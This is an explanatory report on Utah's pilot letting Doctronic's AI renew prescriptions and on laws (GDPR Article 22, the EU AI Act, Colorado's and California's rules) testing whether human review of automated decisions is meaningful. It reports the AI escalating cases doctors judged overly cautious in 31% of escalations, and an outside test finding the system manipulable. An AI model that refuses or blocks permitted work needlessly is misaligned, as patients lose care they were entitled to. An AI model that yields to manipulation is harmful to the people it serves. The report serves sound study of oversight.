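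The agreement doesn't change federal law. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

The original list had 192 drugs and combinations, including lisinopril for high blood pressure, metformin for diabetes, antidepressants, contraceptives and several blood thinners. The state later removed butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, leaving 190. The pilot excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

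### When a case goes to a doctor

A patient creates an account, proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. The patient then answers questions about their condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. A renewal costs $4, according to MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*.

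The system must pass the case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the patient may be having a complication from the drug. It must also pass on cases that exceed set limits on complexity, but the agreement doesn't specify those limits. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of the company's doctors.

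Someone whose label the system can't read, or whose name it can't match, gets a technical support address instead of a doctor.

### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every AI decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every AI decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

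Phase three also includes a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

The important change comes in phase two, when the doctor still reviews every case but may do so after the patient has the pills. The review can limit the harm from a mistake but may come too late to prevent it.

The agreement requires review of all phase two cases, and the state repeated in April 2026 that a clinician would review phase two prescriptions soon after the AI issued them. However, the Fierce Healthcare article *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that the company will check only 10% of cases in that phase.

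The count of 250 is more confusing because the rule has changed. In the agreement, it refers to patients. MedBound Times reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. According to the FAQ, the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but each medication group now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group.

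Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription, so 250 prescriptions could be for far fewer than 250 patients.

Counting by group is still a clear improvement. Under the old rule, blood thinners could have moved to phase two after doctors had reviewed only a handful of blood thinner renewals. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before all the groups can advance. But some of those classes are very broad, so a good record with one drug may be little evidence of how well the AI handles another in the same class. The class for inflammation and pain, for example, contains ibuprofen, the hay fever drug loratadine, and hydroxychloroquine, which treats lupus.

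### Who decides, and on what test

Moving to phase two requires the Office's approval as well as reaching 250. For phase one, the agreement requires Doctronic to report how often the AI approves a renewal, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy, but it sets no pass mark for any of these. It isn't clear whether a higher approval rate is better.

The Office therefore has a lot of discretion. It can also end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and a real pilot needs this kind of credible right to stop. But outsiders cannot tell in advance what result would lead the Office to end it.

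Utah has since set a clearer standard for pilots in which an AI starts a treatment. Before a pilot can move to lighter review, doctors must agree with the AI at least 95% of the time, and the AI must never have missed a "hard stop", a condition that should always block a prescription. The standard still leaves open how to count agreement, and Doctronic's early results would fail a 95% test under one method and pass under another.

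### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. When it recommended renewal, the first doctor agreed 91% of the time and otherwise wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, and at least one of the two agreed with the AI in 97% of its recommendations. Doctors thought the AI was right to escalate 69% of the cases it passed to them and overly cautious in the other 31%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

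For every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second doctor agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| AI escalated the case, doctor agreed | 19 |
| AI escalated the case, doctor thought it overly cautious | 9 |

The 91% figure is more useful than the 97% figure, which is biased upward. A second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had doubts, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If two doctors each approved 91% of renewals at random, without reading them, 99.2% of renewals would get at least one approval.

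The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, says that the doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That would be encouraging, but disputed cases alone can't establish it. Two doctors would have to separately judge the same random sample of requests, preferably without seeing the AI's recommendation.

The doctors also worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in the result. Even if they were conscientious, they may have missed errors, because they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about something, or the patient forgot to mention it, a doctor reading the file might have had no way to know. Drug Topics (2026) gives the example of a patient renewing lisinopril. A pharmacist can measure the patient's blood pressure, but Doctronic's AI can't.

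About three months in, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its system and doctors as worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside test found that people who tried to manipulate the system might succeed, but the Office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

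Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious escalations. The state wrote in its data sheet that less caution would eventually improve access to care, but "we aren't rushing to see that happen".

Waiting makes sense because the extra approvals would come from cases the system had classified as doubtful, which are probably riskier than the ones it already approves. A retuned system could therefore have a higher error rate than the one doctors reviewed in phase one. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford and a member of the state's advisory group, raises a related worry about "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the original received.

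### What 250 cases can reveal

Suppose the doctors reviewed 250 patients' renewals and found no serious error. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

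| Patients reviewed, no serious errors | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 (phases one and two together) | 0.24% |

A rate of 1.2% would mean about 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. The real rate may well be far lower, but phase one couldn't show that, even with no serious errors.

The evidence is weaker for smaller groups. If one patient in ten belongs to a minority group, phase one includes about 25 such patients, and finding no serious errors in their renewals is still compatible with a true rate of one serious error in every nine renewals.

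Bias can stay hidden even when errors occur. If the AI makes a serious error for 4% of the minority and 1% of everyone else, doctors in phase one should expect about one error among the 25 minority patients and two among the other 225. Most of the errors would involve other patients, even though the minority's rate is four times as high. Comparing the rates wouldn't show much either, because if three errors fell on the 250 patients at random, at least one would affect a minority patient 27% of the time. There is also a 36% chance that the minority would have no errors in phase one.

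These calculations assume that the doctors recognise every serious error. If they spot only half, the 1.2% limit doubles to about 2.4%. Radiologists' tendency to go along with a wrong AI suggests that this is plausible.

They also rely on the first patients resembling later ones. People who sign up early for an AI prescription service may be younger, healthier or better with technology than those who join later. The Office has said that an unknown self-selection bias makes it hard to judge the system's safety in the wider population.

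More cases would help, but they would accumulate slowly in a phase three sample. If the service handled 1,000 renewals a month, doctors would review 50 to 100 of them, including only five to ten from the minority. Reviewing 250 of the minority's renewals would take at least two years. Doctors could reach that number much sooner by reviewing a larger share of renewals from small groups.

To check for bias, the Office would need to know which patients belong to which groups, but it and Doctronic agreed to start with data on basic safety and leave effects on specific patient populations until later. This order is understandable because the service has few users, and early comparisons between groups would mostly be noise. But it means that the evidence for leaving phase one does not cover bias, even though any bias could have more effect once the system has more autonomy.

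### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the Office and strongly recommended suspending the programme immediately, pending further discussion. The Board said it learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Its letter dates the agreement to January, more than two months after it was signed. The Board argued that every renewal requires a new clinical judgment about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without one a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for years.

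The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), said that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot and that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. The state also pointed out that the Board is only advisory, and complained that the 11 members who signed the letter had bypassed the open meetings law. It offered the Board access to the pilot's data and a say in future proposals.

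The state had the better argument about phase one. Because a doctor approved each renewal, the immediate danger was probably not much greater than in ordinary practice, where a covering doctor may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at each one. This defence does not cover the later phases, which were the target of the American College of Physicians' criticism. The College objected to any AI that approves renewals without a doctor's review at the time.

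The Board was also right that the state should have consulted it earlier. The Office exists partly to promote innovation, so it helps to consult an outside body that knows the clinical risks and has no such task. A board of clinicians may have its own reasons to protect clinicians' work. That is a reason to deny it a veto, but the state should still ask its opinion.

### What the objection changed

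In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) examined one of the critics' main complaints, that the AI lacks patients' full medical records. The Office conceded that a record of dispensed drugs leaves out information such as recent blood tests, new kidney disease or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. It also acknowledged that this information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot is for.

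In the memo, the Office nevertheless rejected a strict requirement for full records. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might exclude the people the service could help most. Many ordinary renewals also happen without full records. Utah pharmacists, for instance, can dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. The Office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and that it record the reason if they decline.

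This is a reasonable compromise, but part of the argument for it is weak. The memo says the drug list already excludes the medicines for which full records would matter most. But a page later it calls for laboratory tests for four drugs that were on the list: recent results before the AI renews the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, and a blood test for patients who take the diuretic chlorthalidone.

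Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about several of these drugs. The memo also proposed removing flecainide and adding questions about bleeding before each blood thinner renewal and regular visits to a doctor. It also covered Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals under the pilot.

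The Office and the Board have since set up a joint working group, and the Office has started an independent review of Doctronic's data. The slides for the Board included a request for its help evaluating about 40 new proposals. The Board still can't stop a pilot, but its objections have had some effect.

### Where the pilot stands

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one about seven months after the partnership began. The 12-month term ended in October 2026. In late November, the state's FAQ still listed October as the end date and mentioned that the Office would have to decide on any continuation, but it did not list a decision. If the Office has not granted an extension, Doctronic has lost its exemption and the ordinary rules apply again.

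Utah has gone further with other companies. In September 2026 Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI can write first prescriptions for acne creams, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews its decisions daily.

The state has learned something from the first pilot. In this newer kind, two independent doctors must approve each early prescription, and full review must resume after a severe adverse event, according to the FAQ. Outside evaluators must also vet new proposals. But the first stage is even smaller than Doctronic's, and 100 patients without a serious error would still be compatible with a serious error rate of about 3%, which is easier to accept for acne creams than for blood thinners.

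## Laws that test whether a person really decided

Utah agreed to let an AI renew prescriptions before a doctor had looked at them. Laws elsewhere restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, or give people extra rights to challenge them, so courts and regulators have to work out whether a machine or a person really decided. They have become less willing to accept a reviewer's presence as proof of a human decision. The newer rules address what the reviewer knew, how much time they had and whether they could disagree. But these rules don't require organisations to show that their reviewers reduce errors or unequal treatment.

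### The gap in Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person express their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

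The word "solely" limits Article 22 to decisions made without human involvement, so a lender may be able to avoid it by adding a token human step. Suppose a lender's software rejects 200 loan applications a day. If the software sends out the rejections itself, Article 22 applies. If an employee clicks "approve" on each one, the lender can argue that a person made the decision, and the applicants lose their right to contest it even though nobody has considered their cases. The researcher Ben Wagner called this "quasi-automation" in 2019, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026).

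European regulators tried to close the gap with guidelines. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) cites their warning that an organisation can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. But guidelines don't bind courts, and a rejected applicant has almost no way to find out what a reviewer did.

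### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had assessed her, it told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that Article 22 didn't apply to it because the bank had made the decision.

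The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried that otherwise nobody would owe the woman an explanation, because SCHUFA would say it hadn't decided anything and the bank wouldn't know how the score worked.

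After this judgment, an employee's approval at the bank is no longer enough to show that a person made the decision. The question is now whether the bank relies "strongly" on the score, which is a vague standard. The most obvious evidence is how often staff agree with the score, but they may agree without deferring to it. In Dane County, commissioners usually agreed with the risk score's recommendation even when they hadn't seen it. Telling agreement from deference would require cases in which the staff had no score or a wrong one, and few lenders are likely to run that test voluntarily.

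In February 2025 the court strengthened the right to an explanation in a case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the person was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

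### Uber's and Ola's drivers

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case brought by several drivers whom Uber had shut out of its app for suspected fraud. Uber said its software only flagged suspicious activity, which specialists on its risk team then investigated, and at least two of them had to agree. A lower court had accepted this account in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber hadn't made clear what the specialists had done in the drivers' cases or what qualified them to judge. The court considered their involvement little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied and the drivers were entitled to information about how Uber had reached its decisions.

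In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court treated automated fraud scores and earnings profiles, which affected the work drivers received, as decisions covered by the same article.

Requiring two specialists to agree may have been a strong safeguard, but only Uber could show what they had done, because a driver who has lost access to the app can't inspect the risk team's notes. Under the ruling, a general description of the procedure is a weak defence unless the company also has evidence about the individual case.

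Uber had built the software itself. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, points out that Article 22 doesn't make the distinction between developers and deployers found in newer AI laws, so an employer that buys a scoring tool can't leave the question of human involvement to the vendor.

### The United Kingdom's replacement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", so the idea in the European guidelines is now part of the statute.

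The consequences of that classification have changed more. Chambers, a legal publisher, describes the new framework as more permissive. An organisation can generally automate a serious decision without meeting one of the three old exceptions, provided it tells people about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter rules still apply if the decision uses special categories of data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

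Human review has two roles, as Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains. Review before a decision takes effect helps determine whether the decision is solely automated. The law may also require an organisation to provide review afterwards, which usually happens only if someone asks.

One argument for the British approach is that it gives companies less reason to pretend that a person made the decision. A company that might once have paid someone to click "approve" can admit that its software decides and offer a proper appeal. A rejected applicant could easily gain more from that appeal than from a token review. But an appeal helps only those who use it. Robodebt also left it to people to object, and many never did.

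The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies the test to hiring in *Meaningful human involvement*. Helping to design or configure a scoring model doesn't count as involvement in the decisions it later makes. The regulator also expects meaningful human involvement in the decision about every candidate, including those with low scores.

That last condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose 300 people apply for a job and a recruiter has one eight-hour day to review them. If the recruiter divides the time equally, each application gets 96 seconds. If the recruiter reads only the 30 that the AI ranks highest, each gets 16 minutes, but the AI alone has rejected the other 270 people. The law would still treat those 270 rejections as automated, however carefully the recruiter reviewed the other 30 applications.

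### The Joint Committee's finding

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of British MPs and peers, concluded that existing law leaves serious gaps in protection and called for a dedicated AI Bill. It also found that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop doesn't amount to meaningful involvement. According to Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, who advises a government department on science but wrote in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in time.

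This standard of independence is hard to meet. Even very experienced radiologists often went along with an AI's wrong ratings. Reviewers could record their own opinions before seeing the AI's, but that would use up most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

The committee was also concerned that people often don't know AI has affected them. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) notes that they may then find it almost impossible to complain or get compensation. For systems with significant effects, the committee recommended a duty to disclose the use of AI and explain its purpose. The government had two months to respond, but the deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

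### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Courts usually apply Article 22 after a decision has gone wrong. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to apply earlier, when the system is designed. It covers high-risk systems, including many used for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. A company can argue that its tool isn't high-risk because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment, much as SCHUFA argued about its score. But the Act rules out that exemption for any listed system that profiles people.

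The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it as its own, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Where technically feasible, the provider builds the oversight measures into the product. It also has to identify any measures that the deployer, the organisation using the system, should put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these measures must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

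- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely, for example with a stop button

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

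Article 14 is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, but it requires only that reviewers be able to remain aware of it. In the European hiring experiment, a warning about biased advice made no difference to how often professionals followed the advice. A company could also provide everything on the list and employ reviewers who never change a decision, because the Act requires the ability to override but does not specify how often a competent reviewer should use it.

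The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, has proposed a harder test, under which oversight is meaningful only if the reviewer's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions (EDPS, 2025). A careful reviewer who introduces more errors than they correct would fail this test, even if judges could reasonably conclude that the reviewer had time, authority and an independent mind. The document is advisory, so no company has to meet the test.

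### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a security camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

Suppose each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%:

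0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

There is a price. If each person also wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, then 19% of true matches fail, because both people have to accept a match:

1 − 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.19

That is probably a good trade-off for arrest decisions. The second person here can only block a match, whereas the second doctor in Utah's pilot could only add approvals.

The benefit depends on the two people checking the match separately. If the second person sees that a colleague has confirmed the match and goes along with it, the error rate stays near 20%. Even people who work separately can make the same mistake, since they are looking at the same blurred image. People also tend to be worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups they know less well, so two reviewers from similar backgrounds may give less protection to the people whom the software also misidentifies most.

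The rule also has a large exception. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border control and asylum uses from two-person checks if they consider the checks disproportionate. Someone can lose their liberty because of a false match in those settings.

### What the Act says about bias

Under Article 14, oversight should aim to reduce risks to fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. But the article doesn't require reviewers to compare outcomes between groups, and someone looking at individual files could rarely do so.

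Articles 10 and 15 impose more direct duties. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training and test data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. If a system keeps learning after its release, Article 15 requires the provider to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training, as could have happened when the Dutch tax authority gave its reviewers' findings to its model.

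The Act doesn't specify which of the fairness measures that gave conflicting results in Amsterdam to use, or set a maximum difference between groups. It also focuses on the system and its data, so a provider may have complied fully with Article 10 even if recruiters accept a fair model's recommendations for men and reject them for women. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but someone has to notice the pattern first.

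Article 14's duties were supposed to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, along with most of the other high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027. Until then, Article 22 remains the main EU-wide test of whether a person really decided.

### Colorado: a score that someone saw

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into practice. A narrower replacement, signed in May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. As enacted by the Colorado General Assembly, its duties apply to technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The law protects employees and job applicants, among others, so an employer whose recruiter saw an AI score will have to start by explaining why the score didn't materially influence the decision.

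Influence is difficult to observe, so the attorney general adopted rules for establishing it on 19 November. Under Rule 6.2, as quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), an output is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the organisation reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process".

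The organisation can rebut this with evidence about the person who decided. Relevant evidence includes:

- an independent review of "substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT is the law's abbreviation for automated decision-making technology)
- the time reasonably necessary for that review
- the authority to carry it out
- enough expertise in the subject

In an example from Rule 6.3, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the first person on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer has no rebuttal.

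This avoids some of the difficulty with "draws strongly" in the SCHUFA judgment, because nobody has to prove what the manager was thinking. The employer has better access to the evidence and must produce it. But the manager in the example could do everything on the list and still let the AI's ranking influence how they read the interviews.

Staney also notes that the employer can point to a decision that was inconsistent with the AI's output. This is reasonable evidence that the decision-maker felt free to disagree, but poor evidence of careful review, since a careless reviewer can override the AI more often than a careful one. Accepting such evidence also gives an employer a reason to record some disagreement whether or not the AI was wrong.

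A successful rebuttal of the presumption exempts the decision from the duties that depend on the tool's influence. As under Article 22, the applicant loses some rights when a human is involved. An applicant rejected by a manager after a thorough but prejudiced review could have less recourse under this law than one rejected by the software. The presumption determines whether the law covers the tool, not whether the decision was discriminatory.

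### Appeals and enforcement in Colorado

If the law does cover the tool, a rejected applicant can learn what part it played and ask for a person to reconsider. Staney gives these deadlines:

| What the employer must do | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Explain the tool's role to the rejected applicant | 30 days |
| Answer a request for more information | 15 days |
| Confirm a request for human review | 10 days |
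| Complete the human review | 45 days |

AI "may not assist" in the human review, so the new reviewer gets no further AI advice, although they will presumably know that the first result was a rejection. An employer may also have filled the job long before the 45 days are up.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, which gives organisations 60 days to correct a violation and gives applicants no new right to sue. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected to the timetable on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce and asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, or for staged dates. The attorney general's office had said only that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replied that this doesn't bind future enforcement decisions. The objection to the timetable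 is fair, since the attorney general adopted the rules about six weeks before the law's start date. An employer that has never recorded how its recruiters review applications can't easily reconstruct the evidence later.

A court order currently prevents the state from enforcing any of the law. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI company xAI sued over the earlier version in April 2026. According to Staney, the suspension lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. In early December, the judge had not ruled, and the adopted rules were not yet final.

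California's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the two states' thresholds as vastly different. California's regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A manager who considers a score alongside interviews may therefore be outside California's rules, while an employer in Colorado would have to rebut a presumption.

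### California's SB 947: discipline and dismissal

California has a separate law for current employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. It covers discipline and dismissal but sets no human-review test for hiring.

According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the output. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it in the decision.

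This gives the reviewer more power than an ordinary right to override. In many systems, the recommendation stands unless someone finds a good enough reason to change it. Under SB 947, the employer cannot use the output if the reviewer fails to find support for it.

The law is much weaker on what counts as support. The reviewer may use supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses, but the employer can instead use the data that went into the system. Suppose warehouse software recommends dismissing someone because their scanner was idle for 90 minutes. A reviewer opens the scanner log, sees the gap and corroborates the output. The worker had spent that time helping an injured colleague, which doesn't appear in the log. An interview with a supervisor would probably have revealed this, but the text doesn't clearly require one. Robodebt's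 officers had a similar problem with annual income totals.

SmarterArticles compares the new law with practice at an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore, where about 300 full-time workers lost their jobs for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018. A lawyer for Amazon had written that its system generated warnings and dismissals automatically, without input from supervisors. The company responded that supervisors could override the process. Both statements could be true. The power to override doesn't protect workers if supervisors don't review the decisions, or have only the system's productivity figures to go on.

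### Proof and notice under SB 947

Under SB 947, once someone in a case about these review duties has shown that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the burden shifts to the employer to show either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. SB 947 doesn't define "primarily", so employers will probably argue first about what it means.

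Workers may have trouble reaching that point. They can't sue under the law themselves, and only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is small for a large company unless it has many violations. A dismissed worker gets a written notice saying that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a person corroborated the result. The worker can also ask for a description of the data used. But an employer that decides its reliance wasn't primary sends no notice, and the worker may never learn that they had grounds to complain.

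An earlier bill, SB 7, would have required employers to tell workers in advance which systems they used in decisions about them. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, calling its notification requirements unfocused. The notices would have added paperwork for harmless tools, as he objected, but they would also have helped workers challenge an employer's account of how much it relied on a system.

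SB 947 forbids employers to use these systems to break civil rights laws or to infer protected characteristics such as race, but it doesn't require them to compare dismissals across groups. The ban on inference could even discourage some checks for bias, since these can require inferring such characteristics, as Jobindex's researchers had to do for many candidates' gender. An audit that doesn't affect any employee may fall outside the ban, but a cautious employer might still avoid it. Employers can also measure group differences with data that workers provide voluntarily.

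### What an organisation has to prove

The laws differ most in which facts bring a decision within their rules and what an organisation then has to show:

| Law | When its rules apply | What the organisation has to show |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No person was meaningfully involved in a serious decision | That a qualified person really considered the case, or that an exception applies |
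| UK, Articles 22A–D | No person was meaningfully involved in a serious decision | That a person was meaningfully involved, or that people received notice, a chance to respond and human intervention |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system is high-risk | That people can oversee and stop it, and have the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Colorado | An output materially influenced the decision, which the rules presume if the organisation reviewed it | That someone independently reviewed substantial other information, or that the organisation met its disclosure and appeal duties |
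| California, SB 947 | The employer relied on a system for discipline or dismissal | That it didn't rely primarily on the system, or that a person corroborated the output and the worker received notice |

Colorado's test is probably the most useful for finding token reviewers because it calls for evidence of what reviewers did and how much time they had, while Article 14 concerns what they are able to do. California's corroboration rule also calls for evidence about each case, but the employer can take it from the same data the output was based on.

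More detailed records make it easier to blame reviewers for mistakes. SmarterArticles explains that the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. An employer's record that a named recruiter had enough time, authority and expertise also identifies whom to blame. That may be fair if the recruiter could have caught the mistake, but not if the file lacked the information needed to catch it.

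In a 2022 study of 41 policies, which Crick cites, Ben Green argued that the policies often assume people can perform oversight that research suggests they can't perform reliably. Better tests of involvement only partly solve this problem. They can identify a reviewer who clicked "approve" without reading, but they would pass a conscientious reviewer who spends twenty minutes on each file and makes the decisions less accurate.

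A legislature could start with Colorado's kind of evidence and also ask for results. Employers could keep the same kind of override records that would help courts, and compare them by sex, race or age if they have that information. An employer might then discover that its recruiters reject applicants recommended by the AI more often when those applicants are older. Proof that each recruiter had enough time couldn't reveal this.

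## Approval, audit and public review before an algorithm is used

Colorado's rules let an employer prove afterwards that a person really made a decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) would instead require a government agency to show that its staff can catch an algorithm's mistakes, and then win public approval, before using it. Canada's federal government already requires part of this, since departments must score an automated system's risks and publish the result before launch, but they don't have to provide evidence that human review improves the decisions.

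### What 41 policies ask of reviewers

Green examined 41 documents that deal with human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare. They take three approaches:

| Approach | Documents | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict solely automated decisions | 20 | Some human involvement, or extra rights for people when there is none |
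| Stress human discretion | 14 | A person who can depart from the algorithm's advice |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | A reviewer who can disagree, understands the system and considers all the relevant information |

All ten documents about the American risk scores are in the second group. Green included those tools because they were controversial, so the counts don't show how common each approach is in general.

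Green thinks all three approaches fail. Most serious public decisions already involve a person, so restricting solely automated decisions doesn't affect them. Discretion helps only if people can tell when the algorithm is wrong, and American judges often used theirs to detain more people. Against the third approach, he cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm's advice even when it was wrong, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training. An algorithm can also change people's priorities. In simulated cases, judges and law students gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score.

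Green's conclusion that people can't reliably do any of the oversight these policies ask of them now looks too sweeping. He acknowledged one exception, the child welfare staff in Allegheny County. Since then, radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial have sensibly declined to recall many of the women their AI rated most suspicious. Review works in some places, but it's hard to tell in advance where, which is still a good reason to make an agency test its reviewers.

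### False security and misplaced blame

Green's other objection is that a human reviewer makes a faulty tool look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, as long as they used their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score that can't change any sentence can't improve sentencing, so there is no reason to use it.

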